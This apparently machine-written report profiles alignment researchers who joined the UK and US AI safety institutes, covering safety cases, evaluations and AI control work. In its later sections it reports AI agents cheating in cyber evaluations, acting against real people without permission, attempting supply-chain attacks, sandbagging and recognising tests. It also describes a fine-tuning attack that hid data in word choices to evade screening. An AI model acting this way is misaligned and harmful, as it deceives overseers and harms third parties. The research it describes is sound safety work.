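# Senior alignment researchers in government AI safety institutes, 2023 to 2025

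## Government AI safety institutes and the alignment researchers who joined them

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI systems and advise officials on the risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan followed soon after. IAPS's *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a think-tank survey, groups these three together as technical government institutions with a clear safety mandate.

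A few of the people who joined the institutes had led research on AI alignment, the technical work of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Geoffrey Irving came to the UK institute from Google DeepMind, where he ran a safety team. Paul Christiano came to the US institute from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit he had founded. Both went back to leading alignment research in 2026. Their moves, and a couple of less famous ones, offer some evidence about what a public body gains by hiring a senior researcher from a small field, and what happens to the research, junior colleagues and plans left behind.

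### Alignment research and evaluation

Some writers use "alignment" for AI safety research as a whole. The narrower sense matters for these careers because the institutes started out doing evaluation rather than alignment. An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do, without changing the model. For instance, a tester might measure a model's skill at cyberattack by giving it access to many computers with known flaws, instructing it to break into each one, and counting its successes.

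Alignment research tries to change how a model behaves, or to explain why it behaves as it does. One example is debate, Irving's best-known contribution, which addresses a problem with supervision. A person who cannot tell whether a long proof or a large program is correct cannot reliably reward a model for getting it right. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a weaker judge picks the winner. Researchers hope that the opponent of a false claim will point to the exact step where it fails, so that the judge has to check only that step. Much of the research tries to find out when this hope is justified. An honest debater might have no advantage over a clever dishonest one. Even if the advantage exists in theory, ordinary training might never find the honest strategy, and the founders of Resolution, the nonprofit that Irving co-founded in 2026, say the method would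 then be useless.

The same founders say they aim to find principled reasons to expect that good behaviour in situations people control, such as training and tests, will carry over to situations people cannot control. Evaluations sample only situations people control, which is the main reason even a well-run evaluation programme does not replace alignment research.

Government safety testing and alignment research overlap. *AI Safety Institute*, the third progress report by the UK institute's chair, Ian Hogarth (2024), set out four areas for testing. The first three were misuse, including help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks; the effects of AI on individuals and society; and the strength of developers' safeguards on their models. The fourth, autonomous systems, included tests of whether a model could copy itself, deceive people or create more powerful models. Testing for deception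 is close to an alignment researcher's concerns, and someone who has spent years thinking about how training produces deception will probably design a better test.

A safety case, which combines the two kinds of work, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. In the simplest version, evaluations show that the model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon. Once a model can help, the argument needs a different basis, perhaps safeguards that testers have tried and failed to break. For a system capable enough to get around its safeguards, the case would need some reason to believe that the system does not try, and only alignment research could supply that. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), a farewell essay on his time at the institute, Irving estimates that safety cases made up roughly 80% of his technical advising when he began.

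### What a senior researcher does

A list of publications leaves out most of a research leader's work. The leader first has to choose a problem, and a poor choice can waste a year of a capable team's time. Resolution's founders write that research needs judgment about which theorems to prove and which experiments to run, and that people acquire this judgment through long experience and intensive mentorship. They suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

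Hiring depends on the same judgment, applied to other people. Under Resolution's plan, a few research directors control the direction, hiring and culture of their own areas. The founders compare this with the way some sciences give successful professors larger laboratories, partly because those professors are good at spotting talent. Leaders spend most of the rest of the week on supervision and review, including talking a junior researcher out of a dead end, reading unfinished drafts, and noticing that an experiment could not have distinguished between two explanations. Some of this work happens outside the leader's own organisation. MATS pairs newcomers to AI safety with established mentors, and its profile *Paul Christiano* lists him under subjects from interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) to technical governance.

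The core of a senior researcher's job is agenda leadership, which means choosing a line of research, recruiting people to it and deciding what to try next. Coauthors can finish a paper after its lead author takes a government post, but it is much less clear that they can take over the choosing and recruiting. Comparing publication counts before and after a move would therefore miss a good part of any loss.

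Resolution has a stake in its account, because its founders were seeking an initial $100 million to $150 million for an organisation that would gather senior researchers in one place. But they also write, against their own interest, that a shortage of experienced people who can found teams already limits how fast funders can spend money on alignment, and that their own recruiting may worsen the shortage. If they are right, a government that hires one such person draws on the same short supply.

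### The UK institute

The UK institute is the older of the two. Computer Weekly traces it to April 2023, when the government announced a £100 million AI Foundation Model Taskforce. The taskforce sat inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had about 1,500 civil servants. When Hogarth arrived as chair in June, only one researcher in the department had experience of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to take the job. On 7 September, in its first progress report since being renamed, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said its team had more than 50 years of combined frontier AI experience.

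In its second report, seven weeks after the first, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said its hardest challenge was persuading leading AI researchers to join the government. It could not match what companies paid, and it named the prestige and learning opportunities at leading AI organisations as further obstacles. Instead, it offered a mission, early access to the companies' models, and a share in a new public supercomputer in Bristol.

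In November 2023, at the time of the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. Nine leading AI companies agreed at the summit to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release. According to Hogarth, the institute had 23 technical researchers by 5 February 2024 and aimed for a team of 50 to 60 by the end of the year. A report from the institute that spring gave the number as over 30. The institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note above Irving's essay *Why I joined AISI*. *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, a Cooperative AI Foundation announcement about a member of the institute's staff, describes an expansion "from dozens to hundreds of staff" over the two years to 2026, a figure that includes many employees who are not researchers.

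In its first months, the institute measured its progress in combined years of frontier AI experience. The total rose from 3 in June 2023 to 150 in late October and 168 the following January. This measure is reasonable enough as a recruiting target, but it doesn't account for leadership. Hogarth credited Irving with eight years in machine learning, so Irving counts the same as two engineers with four years each.

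### The US institute

On 1 November 2023, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced a US AI Safety Institute in *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023). The institute would sit within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. Its tasks were to help write standards for testing AI models and keeping them safe and secure, to work on ways of verifying which content AI had generated, and to give researchers places to test for risks.

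The US AI Safety Institute's first budget was small. *Young, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), dated 7 March and issued by the Office of Senator Todd Young, put the initial funding at $10 million, while the Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding* put it at "up to $10 million". The budget has hardly changed since. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News dated 8 November 2026, gives the allocation as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, which would make the UK figure about $80 million.

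Elizabeth Kelly became director of the U.S. institute and Elham Tabassi its chief technology officer in February 2024. In April the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, added five more people to the leadership, including Christiano as Head of AI Safety. The U.S. Department of Commerce described his job in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* as designing and conducting tests of frontier models, chiefly for capabilities that matter to national security, and giving guidance on testing and on reducing risks. This is evaluation by the definitions above, so he changed his field as well as his employer. The UK institute had a broader scope. Hogarth wrote in February 2024 that it wanted to look beyond evaluations to foundational safety research, and it later built an alignment team.

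The US institute has changed its name twice. In June 2025 the next Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) kept the new centre within the agency and described it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. In the autumn of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) still used the old name on 9 September, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the new one on 12 October. According to NIST's page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its evaluations focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical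 weapons. The page does not list research on how to align models among the centre's tasks.

### Which careers count

Hundreds of people with some knowledge of AI have entered government since 2023, but most of their careers show nothing about what alignment research lost. The useful cases are people who led a technical alignment agenda or group before taking a post in a public body.

This report classifies people by the work they led before joining, whatever their government title, which leaves out some of the most senior figures at both institutes. Chris Summerfield became a research director in London in January 2024, on the same level as Irving, but he is a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford (Wadham College, *Christopher Summerfield is appointed Research Director at the UK AI Safety Institute*, 2024) and came to lead work on AI's effects on society. Jade Leung, who came from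 OpenAI and became the UK institute's chief technology officer, is a harder case. Hogarth called her a pioneer of safety protocols, but her work at OpenAI was on governance: regulation, international arrangements, and the safety protocols a company should follow for its next models. This report therefore excludes her. Of the five people Raimondo named in April 2024, only Christiano qualifies. The others included Adam Russell, a social anthropologist, and Rob Reich, a political scientist.

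A seat on an advisory board does not count as a post either. Christiano joined the UK Taskforce's board in September 2023 while still at ARC, so he counts as holding a post only from April 2024.

Four people remain, and two of them are marginal cases. David Krueger plainly qualifies as an alignment researcher, having led a Cambridge group working on deep learning and alignment, but his role at the Taskforce was consultative and lasted about six months. Yarin Gal is marginal because it is doubtful whether his earlier career counts as alignment research. The Taskforce introduced him as a leader in machine learning and head of Oxford's Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning Group, and did not mention alignment. He is included mainly for comparison, because he was the Taskforce's first research director and kept his university post. The UK AI Security Institute's *AISI Team* page still listed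 him as a research director after the institute was renamed in February 2025.

Irving and Christiano are clearly senior alignment researchers. Before joining DeepMind, Irving led a team at OpenAI working on safety and language model alignment. Christiano ran OpenAI's language model alignment team and did foundational work there on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. He had also launched an early project to evaluate frontier models from outside the companies that build them, which is now the nonprofit METR. The source for Irving's current title is 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him for its podcast. Christiano lists his posts at ARC and the US centre on his personal site, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced his seat on its board.

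Four careers are too few for statistics, and they include only people who agreed to join. The best comparison would be people who turned the Taskforce down in 2023 and stayed in research, but there is no public list of them.

| Name | Earlier post | Government post | Dates in government | Present or last recorded post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yarin Gal | Head of the Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning Group, Oxford | Research Director, UK institute | From September 2023 | Associate professor at Oxford, kept alongside the government post |
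| David Krueger | Head of a deep learning and alignment group, Cambridge | Consultant on the research programme, UK Taskforce | About six months, 2023 to early 2024 | Returned to academic work and advocacy on AI safety |
| Geoffrey Irving | Head of the Scalable Alignment Team, Google DeepMind | Research Director, then Chief Scientist, UK institute | April 2024 to 2026 | Cofounder and chief scientist, Resolution |
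| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center; earlier head of language model alignment, OpenAI | Head of AI Safety, later technical lead, then technical adviser, US institute | From April 2024 | Executive director, Alignment Research Center; technical adviser, US institute; board member, OpenAI Foundation |

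## Yarin Gal and David Krueger at the UK Frontier AI Taskforce

Yarin Gal of Oxford and David Krueger of Cambridge were the first academics the Frontier AI Taskforce named as helping to shape its research. It announced both on 7 September 2023, eight weeks before the Bletchley summit. Gal would join as Research Director and remain an associate professor. Krueger would work with the Taskforce as it scoped its research programme in the run-up to the summit. In the announcement, the Taskforce did not specify how much of his week either man would give, and it mentioned neither in its October report.

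### Titles and dates

Gal had probably started by 20 September, when his Oxford group, OATML, posted the appointment in its *News*. Krueger seems to have started earlier, around August, a few weeks before the announcement, since Hogarth thanked him on 5 February 2024 for six months of help.

Krueger's title is less certain. CIFAR's *David Krueger*, a profile from the Canadian research organisation that funds his present chair, gives his former post as "a Research Director at the UK AI Security Institute", but evidence from the time suggests he did not hold that title. Computer Weekly reported a "consultative role" in September 2023. In February 2024, Hogarth listed the institute's three research directors as Gal, Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield, and separately thanked Krueger for helping to set the organisation up.

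Krueger may still have held the title of research director informally. Hogarth also wrote in February that he had announced Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on the social harms of AI, as a research director in October, but the October report had introduced her without that title. People at the Taskforce may therefore have used the title more freely than its reports suggest. Going by what the government published, though, Krueger was an adviser who helped to scope the programme.

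### What each had led

Gal's group worked on uncertainty in neural networks, particularly how to tell when a network's answer is unreliable. An ordinary network's output doesn't reliably show whether its answer is right or wrong. Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani offered one remedy in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2016). Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random part of the network at each step. Engineers normally disable it after training. Gal and Ghahramani left it on, ran the same input through the network many times, and measured how much the answers varied. Wide variation indicates high uncertainty.

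The group later adapted the idea to language models. A researcher asks a model the same question several times, sorts the answers by meaning, and computes the semantic entropy, H = −Σ p(c) log p(c), where p(c) is the share of answers with meaning c. High entropy suggests that the model is making something up. Ten answers that all mean "Paris" give an entropy of zero, however differently the model phrases them, while an even split between two cities gives log 2, or about 0.69.

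This is valuable safety work, but it shows why Gal is a marginal case as an alignment researcher. Semantic entropy detects arbitrary errors, so a model that told the same lie every time would score zero. Some of his students were already working closer to alignment. *How to Catch an AI Liar*, a 2023 preprint that Gal co-wrote, describes a way to detect lies by asking a model a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie and feeding the answers to a simple statistical classifier.

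Krueger's group in Cambridge's Computational and Biological Learning lab worked directly on alignment. The reference page *What is David Krueger working on?* gives the best-known example of this work. Researchers trained an AI agent to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the top right corner. It could still navigate mazes well, but it had learned the wrong goal, and no test in mazes like the training ones would have exposed the mistake. Alignment researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

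Krueger also had a connection inside the department. *David Scott Krueger*, a profile from Mila, the Montreal research institute where he now works, lists a paper he wrote with Nitarshan Rajkumar, the doctoral student who had been the department's only frontier AI researcher. Rajkumar was hiring for the Taskforce with Hogarth in July 2023, so he may have brought Krueger in. Rajkumar himself left in August 2024, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024).

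### What the Taskforce had built by the summit

By the end of October 2023 the Taskforce had a team, a programme of demonstrations and 11 partner organisations. Among them, ARC Evals had experience of testing whether models could copy themselves and acquire resources, Trail of Bits worked on cybersecurity, and Apollo Research was studying deceptive behaviour and the loss of human control. The Taskforce was still working with the leading companies to secure the access to their models that they had promised in June, and the Bristol supercomputer had not yet been built.

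On the first day of the summit, Taskforce researchers were to give ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. The government also issued a discussion paper, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023). Its acknowledgements list eight outside reviewers, including Paul Christiano, but not the officials who wrote it.

Very little of this can be traced to Gal or Krueger. The Taskforce announced its partnerships with ARC Evals, Trail of Bits and several others on the same day as Gal's appointment, so he is unlikely to have arranged them. Krueger had already joined. The demonstration on loss of control and the partnership with Apollo are close to Krueger's research, but the Taskforce's reports don't connect him with either.

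Gal's clearest contribution is the team that tests developers' safeguards, which he founded, according to his profile on OATML's site. The team probably did most of its growing after the Bletchley summit, since safeguards was not one of the four demonstration topics there and the institute was still advertising for someone to lead its safeguards analysis in February 2024.

### Gal's group during the post

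One might expect fewer papers from Gal if the government post had cut into his research. ML Anthology's *Gal, Yarin*, a list of his publications at machine learning venues, has 15 papers for 2021, 14 for 2022, 9 for 2023, 10 for 2024 and 12 for 2025, excluding workshop papers.

The drop in 2023 came too early for Gal's post to have caused it. Submissions to NeurIPS, the last big machine learning conference of the year, closed in May 2023, and Gal joined the Taskforce in September. Papers that he and his students wrote while he was a director would mostly have appeared from the middle of 2024, when the count was rising again.

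Older work also inflates the 2024 figures. Gal published two papers in *Nature* that summer, both listed in the online bibliography *Yarin Gal* but not in ML Anthology. One applied semantic entropy to false statements by language models. The other found that models deteriorate when developers train them indiscriminately on text produced by earlier models. Both grew out of papers from the first half of 2023.

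The subjects of the papers changed more than their number. None of the 14 papers from 2022 is about attacks on AI systems or their harmful use, but six of the 12 from 2025 are. Some of this change would have happened anyway, because much of the field had moved to language models by then. But Xander Davies, who became Gal's doctoral student in 2024, co-wrote four of those six papers. According to MATS's *Xander Davies*, he also leads the institute's red teaming group, which attacks the safeguards on frontier models to improve them.

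One of the four is *AgentHarm*, which tests whether AI agents will carry out 110 malicious tasks in areas such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment. If an attacker has bypassed an agent's safeguards, the agent scores highly only if it can still complete a task with several steps. Leading models complied with malicious requests surprisingly often, even without an attack on their safeguards.

Another of the four is about companies that let customers train a model further on their own data. A company can screen each training example for dangerous content. Davies, Gal and their colleagues got around this screening by hiding information in the choice between equally innocent wordings, so that no single example looked suspicious. The attack worked against OpenAI's service.

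In 2025, Irving joined Gal and Davies on a third kind of project. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether a developer could stop an openly released model from helping with biological weapons by removing the relevant text from its training data. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered data. These models held up well against attempts to train the knowledge back in, whereas earlier defences had rarely survived more than a few dozen steps of such training. *Open-Source AI Safety* (2025), a news item from Gal's college, Christ Church, describes him as the senior author and the work as a joint effort of Oxford, the institute and the nonprofit EleutherAI.

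All of this research is on misuse, so it isn't alignment research in the narrow sense. Still, the post seems to have drawn an established university group further into AI safety, while the group continued its older work on uncertainty.

The number of new doctoral students is a better sign of whether the post held back Gal's research group, because a busy professor can put off taking new ones. OATML's current list has three full doctoral students who started in 2023, two who started in 2024, one in 2025 and five in 2026. Oxford would normally have chosen the 2023 entrants before Gal took the post, so the low numbers for 2024 and 2025 coincide with his time as a director. OATML's *Group Members* also lists 12 older students who left in 2023 or 2024, most after four to six years, which suggests that they finished normally.

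The post may well have caused the dip in the group's intake, though the loss is small. Intake had varied before, from six in 2018 to perhaps three in 2019, and a shortage of funding or suitable applicants could also explain the dip. Gal has five postdoctoral researchers who started in 2024 or later, and postdocs often do much of the daily supervision.

Gal stepped down as director sometime after February 2025 and is now an expert adviser to the institute and a full professor at Oxford. He does not appear to have published an account of his time in government.

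### Why Krueger left

Krueger has been much more outspoken. In 2026 he gave two interviews to Henri Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, and said he "quit pretty quickly", mainly because he could not continue his public outreach while working for the government and because he thought the work was inadequate to the risk. The institute was doing technical research and safety testing, and in his view testing is immature, gives "false assurances" and will predictably fail. Mattila reports that Krueger has called many of the methods "silly" and "BS".

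Krueger said this more than two years later, while leading a campaign whose case depends partly on testing being inadequate. But his first reason is consistent with evidence from the time. He had initiated the 2023 statement, signed by the heads of the leading AI companies, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hogarth wrote in February 2024 that Krueger was returning to "academia and advocacy".

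His second reason may also predate the job. In *David Krueger*, a Future of Life Institute profile from his Cambridge years, he writes that technical research may matter but is "unlikely to play a decisive" role, because the underlying problem is global coordination. He may have already doubted that a research team could do enough when he joined the Taskforce.

In his criticism, Krueger pointed to a recent Anthropic release in which, by his account, the company was fairly sure that its models recognised when they were being tested. That is a serious problem for anyone who uses good behaviour in tests to show that a model is safe. It matters less when a test finds a danger, so a government can still learn a lot from bad results. If a model helps a tester break into a computer, it has that ability whether or not it recognised the test.

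Krueger continued his technical work during and after his time at the Taskforce. In 2024 he moved from Cambridge to the University of Montreal and its partner institute Mila. His six months at the Taskforce were too short for a before-and-after count of his papers to show much, but their subjects show some continuity. The bibliography *David Krueger* includes a July 2025 preprint on reducing goal misgeneralisation, the problem in the cheese maze. MATS's *David Krueger* lists him as a mentor and gives his Montreal post.

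He was also turning to questions about society. His dblp bibliography, *David Krueger 0001*, lists him as a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He told Mattila that companies and governments serve human interests partly because they need people to run them. If AI takes over the work and the decisions, that constraint weakens, even if no AI system rebels.

In 2025 Krueger founded Evitable, a nonprofit that campaigns to end the race to build superintelligence. He took leave from his faculty job for 2026 and was not accepting new students. He stepped back further from technical alignment for this advocacy than he had for his six months in London. The government post may have strengthened his doubts about technical work, but he was already campaigning when he arrived.

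### Keeping a professorship

Neither man had to give up a research group to work for the government. A professor in Gal's position can still choose students, set the group's direction and apply for grants, but he has less time. Students may wait longer for comments, and he may never start a project that he would otherwise have started.

A researcher who resigns from an AI company loses much more at once. Their team gets a new manager, who may prefer other problems, and they lose access to the company's computers and unreleased models. To go back, they have to find another employer or found a new organisation.

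The arrangement has drawbacks for the government. People with another job to return to can leave easily, and by February 2024 both Krueger and Chowdhury had stepped back, Chowdhury partly to concentrate on other projects. Part-time officials may also have outside interests, such as Gal's work advising several companies. The Taskforce said its appointments would follow the department's normal rules on conflicts of interest.

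In return, the institute got access to a university group as well as its professor. Davies could lead a team in government while writing a doctorate under Gal on closely related problems. The arrangement also means that the same papers count as output for both Oxford and the institute, so adding their totals would count those papers twice.

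## Geoffrey Irving at the UK AI Safety Institute, 2024 to 2026

Geoffrey Irving gave up more to join the institute than Gal or Krueger did. In December 2023 he agreed to leave Google DeepMind, where he led the Scalable Alignment Team. According to *Geoffrey Irving*, a profile by the AI safety nonprofit LawZero, the team worked on the safety of both language models and artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work). Earlier, he had co-led a Google project on proving theorems with neural networks and had worked on computational physics and geometry at employers including Pixar.

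The government announced Irving's appointment in February 2024. In UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher*, he said companies, government and civil society would have to coordinate as AI grew more powerful, and that this "requires deep capability within government". He started in April, after some months of family travel and formalising interval arithmetic, a way of computing with guaranteed error bounds.

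Irving joined the institute as a research director. He still had that title on its team page after it was renamed the UK AI Security Institute in February 2025, so he must have become chief scientist later. In May 2026, after about two years at the institute, he announced that he would leave for family reasons, move back to the San Francisco Bay Area and start an alignment research nonprofit, which became Resolution.

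### His argument for joining

Irving published his reasons in October 2024, six months into the job, beginning with the pace of safety research. He wrote that every existing technical approach still had conceptual or empirical milestones to reach before anyone could rely on it with confidence. Researchers had known about many of the problems for years but had made slow progress, while AI advanced quickly. He expected many of the methods to work in principle, given enough time.

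Irving thought governments might provide that time by helping companies coordinate on safer choices. He believed most people at AI companies meant well, but that the market pushed them to put speed ahead of caution. Governments could help only if officials understood the risks and how uncertain they were, so someone with technical knowledge had to explain this to them.

Finally, he argued that all of AI safety lacked staff, but technical work close to policy lacked them most, especially senior researchers, so one more senior person would achieve more there than in a company's safety team. He added, "It would be bad if all technical safety folk were policy-adjacent", and claimed only that a few more people should move.

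Irving's argument for joining the institute depends mostly on policy work being even shorter of people than safety research, and he gave no numbers for either. Without that comparison, the slow pace of safety research could be a reason for someone who leads it well to stay and speed it up. Irving consulted many people before deciding, and all but one thought the institute was the better choice.

Irving also had a more personal reason. Safety work inside a company can speed up AI progress as well as make it safer. He thought the benefits outweighed the speedup in many cases, but he found the arguments uncomfortable to live with every day, and he was relieved to do work he was confident was good overall.

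### His reassessment in 2026

In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving writes that he saw his move to the institute as setting technical safety research aside to advise on policy. He believed that most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside an AI company, which had the computing power and the closest access to the best models. He had changed his mind by the time he left, and now calls this belief "a bad take".

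He says some research is easiest to do inside a company, such as work that needs full access to the internals of the most capable models. But people who work there can come to see that research as the only kind that matters. He blames this partly on company culture and "a dose of groupthink", and thinks it leaves untried some promising strategies that independent organisations could take up.

This makes it harder to judge how much Irving gave up by moving. If good safety research is possible outside the companies, he could do some of it at the institute, and by October 2024 he was spending most of his time on safety case research. He therefore gave up less than he had expected. But he could have founded an independent alignment organisation in 2024 instead of 2026, and compared with that option, he seems to have given up more by spending two years in government. Irving doesn't make this second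 comparison. He says his reasons for joining still hold and calls the institute his favourite job to date. He was also about to launch an independent organisation when he wrote in praise of independent research.

### The Safety Case Team

When Irving was deciding whether to join, he asked what he would work on if the institute already had evaluations covered. Someone asked him what he thought, and he wrote a long list of topics on the whiteboard. Safety cases became the main one, and the institute started a Safety Case Team shortly after he arrived.

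In August 2024 the UK AI Security Institute said that nobody could yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the day. It proposed to write sketches instead, each setting out the argument and evidence it would expect for one safety method. AI companies were publishing safety frameworks, documents in which a developer names the main risks of its models and says how it will measure and reduce them. In the February 2025 post *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton, Irving and colleagues counted more than 11 such frameworks and proposed safety cases as a way to put them into practice.

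The institute later split the team into several. Irving explains the split by how much is known about each risk. Developers broadly agree on how someone might misuse a model to make a biological weapon, and they have safeguards that the institute can try to break. They disagree widely about whether and how people might lose control of an AI system. When the institute began its research on control, meaning ways to contain a model that may be working against its users, no developer had such defences, so researchers had to simulate some and attack those. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitoring systems of this kind. Irving describes alignment as "subtler still".

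Irving gives no date for the split, but posts on the AI Safety Institute (AISI) blog suggest it happened in the spring of 2025. The last post filed under "Safety Cases" appeared that February and the first under "Control" in April. AISI kept using safety cases after the team split, and its red team published an example for misuse safeguards in May.

### A safety case for cyberattacks

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed public example from the team's first year. Irving and three others at the institute wrote it with three researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a policy research organisation. The template shows how a developer could argue that a model is safe to release because, even without safeguards, it lacks the skill to make cyberattacks much worse.

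The argument starts from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This is too vague to test, so the argument divides it into smaller claims until each is specific enough for evidence to settle. The first division is between conventional and novel attacks. Nobody can test for an attack that nobody has imagined, so the developer promises to watch for novel attacks after release, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. These promises are much weaker for an open-weight model, which anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

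For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one example, a person with some technical knowledge but no security expertise uses the AI model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The example starts with the easiest attacks that could do serious harm, because a model that is no help with those is unlikely to be much help with harder ones. The claim is then that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

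Testers cannot let amateurs attack a real power grid, so they use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. One set of exercises covers finding flaws and another covers exploiting them. To set the pass mark, testers need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search. They then test the AI model alone and with people using it. If the model stays below the apprentice's score, the lowest claim holds and supports the ones above it.

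It does so only if the exercises resemble real attacks, the pass mark is right, and the testers have drawn out everything the model can do. The paper lists possible failures, called defeaters. A developer in a hurry to release might pick exercises that its model does badly on. A hostile state might have better data for training the model further. The model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, though the paper describes the models of 2024 as very unlikely to be capable of it.

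The template treats every claim as either true or false, and the paper suggests that later versions could attach probabilities. This could matter when a safety case depends on many claims. If it needs ten independent claims to hold and each is 95% likely, the chance that all ten hold is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

Safety cases in other industries also cover a longer period than the cyber template does. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal method to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and describes the safety case as a document that engineers begin at the start of development and maintain until they retire the system. The cyber template is mainly about the decision to release a model, though it notes that developers will also need assurances before they train one.

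### What the institute found

For its first two years, the institute shared most of its test results only with government and the companies. But in December 2025 it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on tests of more than 30 models. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2023 and 50% in late 2025. Their success rate on software tasks that take a person at least an hour rose from under 5% to over 40%.

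Models overtook people with PhDs on the institute's open-ended biology questions in 2024 and were well ahead a year later. In one experiment, the institute asked non-experts to write a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times higher for those who used frontier models than for those who had only the internet.

Safeguards had improved too, though unevenly. Testers needed about 40 times as much expert effort to get around one model's biological safeguards as they had needed for another model released six months earlier. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. In tests related to loss of control, models' success rate on the skills they would need to copy themselves rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but the tests used simplified environments. Models could sometimes sandbag, or deliberately underperform,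 when told to, but the institute had no evidence that any did so unprompted.

The institute's best-known result of 2026 concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on expert-level exercises 73% of the time. No model could complete these exercises before April 2025. The institute had also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

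The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no human defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute therefore would not say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. The model failed a second simulation, set in an industrial plant. Within weeks, a newer version completed the company network simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

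The institute's estimates of the trend changed just as quickly. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 the institute thought the length of cyber tasks that models could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, which raised the implied growth from about 2.8 times a year to about 5.9 times. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend as well.

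These results undermine the cyber safety case that Irving had helped write less than two years before. In late 2023, a developer could plausibly have argued that its model was no better than an apprentice, but nobody could argue this for a model that succeeds at most expert-level exercises. Its developer would need to base the case on something else, such as safeguards or control. Both are weak for open-weight models, and in July 2026 the institute found that the best of these were only four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks.

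The institute started out mostly measuring dangerous skills, but some later findings also concern what models tend to do, including an alignment failure in its own testing. In July it reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. It then disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission during a routine cyber test. A follow-up in October examined why Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which involves tampering with software or services the target depends on. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did similar things in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models.

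Irving can take only a small share of the credit for these tests. The PDF edition of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists him among dozens of contributors, and the reports from the summer and autumn of 2026 came after he announced his departure.

### Advice to ministers and officials

Irving's influence on policy is harder to trace. He says that in his first few days officials asked him to check that the wording of the Seoul Commitments was technically accurate. AI companies made these safety promises at an international summit in South Korea in May 2024. AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published the week of the summit, confirms that he was one of the institute's research directors and that the team was attending. The timing fits his account, but no public document shows which words he changed.

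He also reports many cases in which technical research shaped important policy choices by the British and other governments. Most of this happened in private, and he asks readers to take it on trust. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), written by the institute's director at the time, supports the general picture. It describes briefings and exercises with national security agencies and other parts of government, but doesn't name the people who gave the advice.

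Irving joined policy discussions and advised the institute's researchers. At first, about 80% of his technical advice was on safety cases, and the rest ranged from statistics to forecasts of AI progress. By the end of the two years, 20% was on alignment, and he spread the other 80% across most of the institute's research teams, with a focus on catastrophic risk. An AISI job advertisement supports one example of this wider work, naming him as adviser to a new team on the risks of AI agents. The percentages are his own rough figures.

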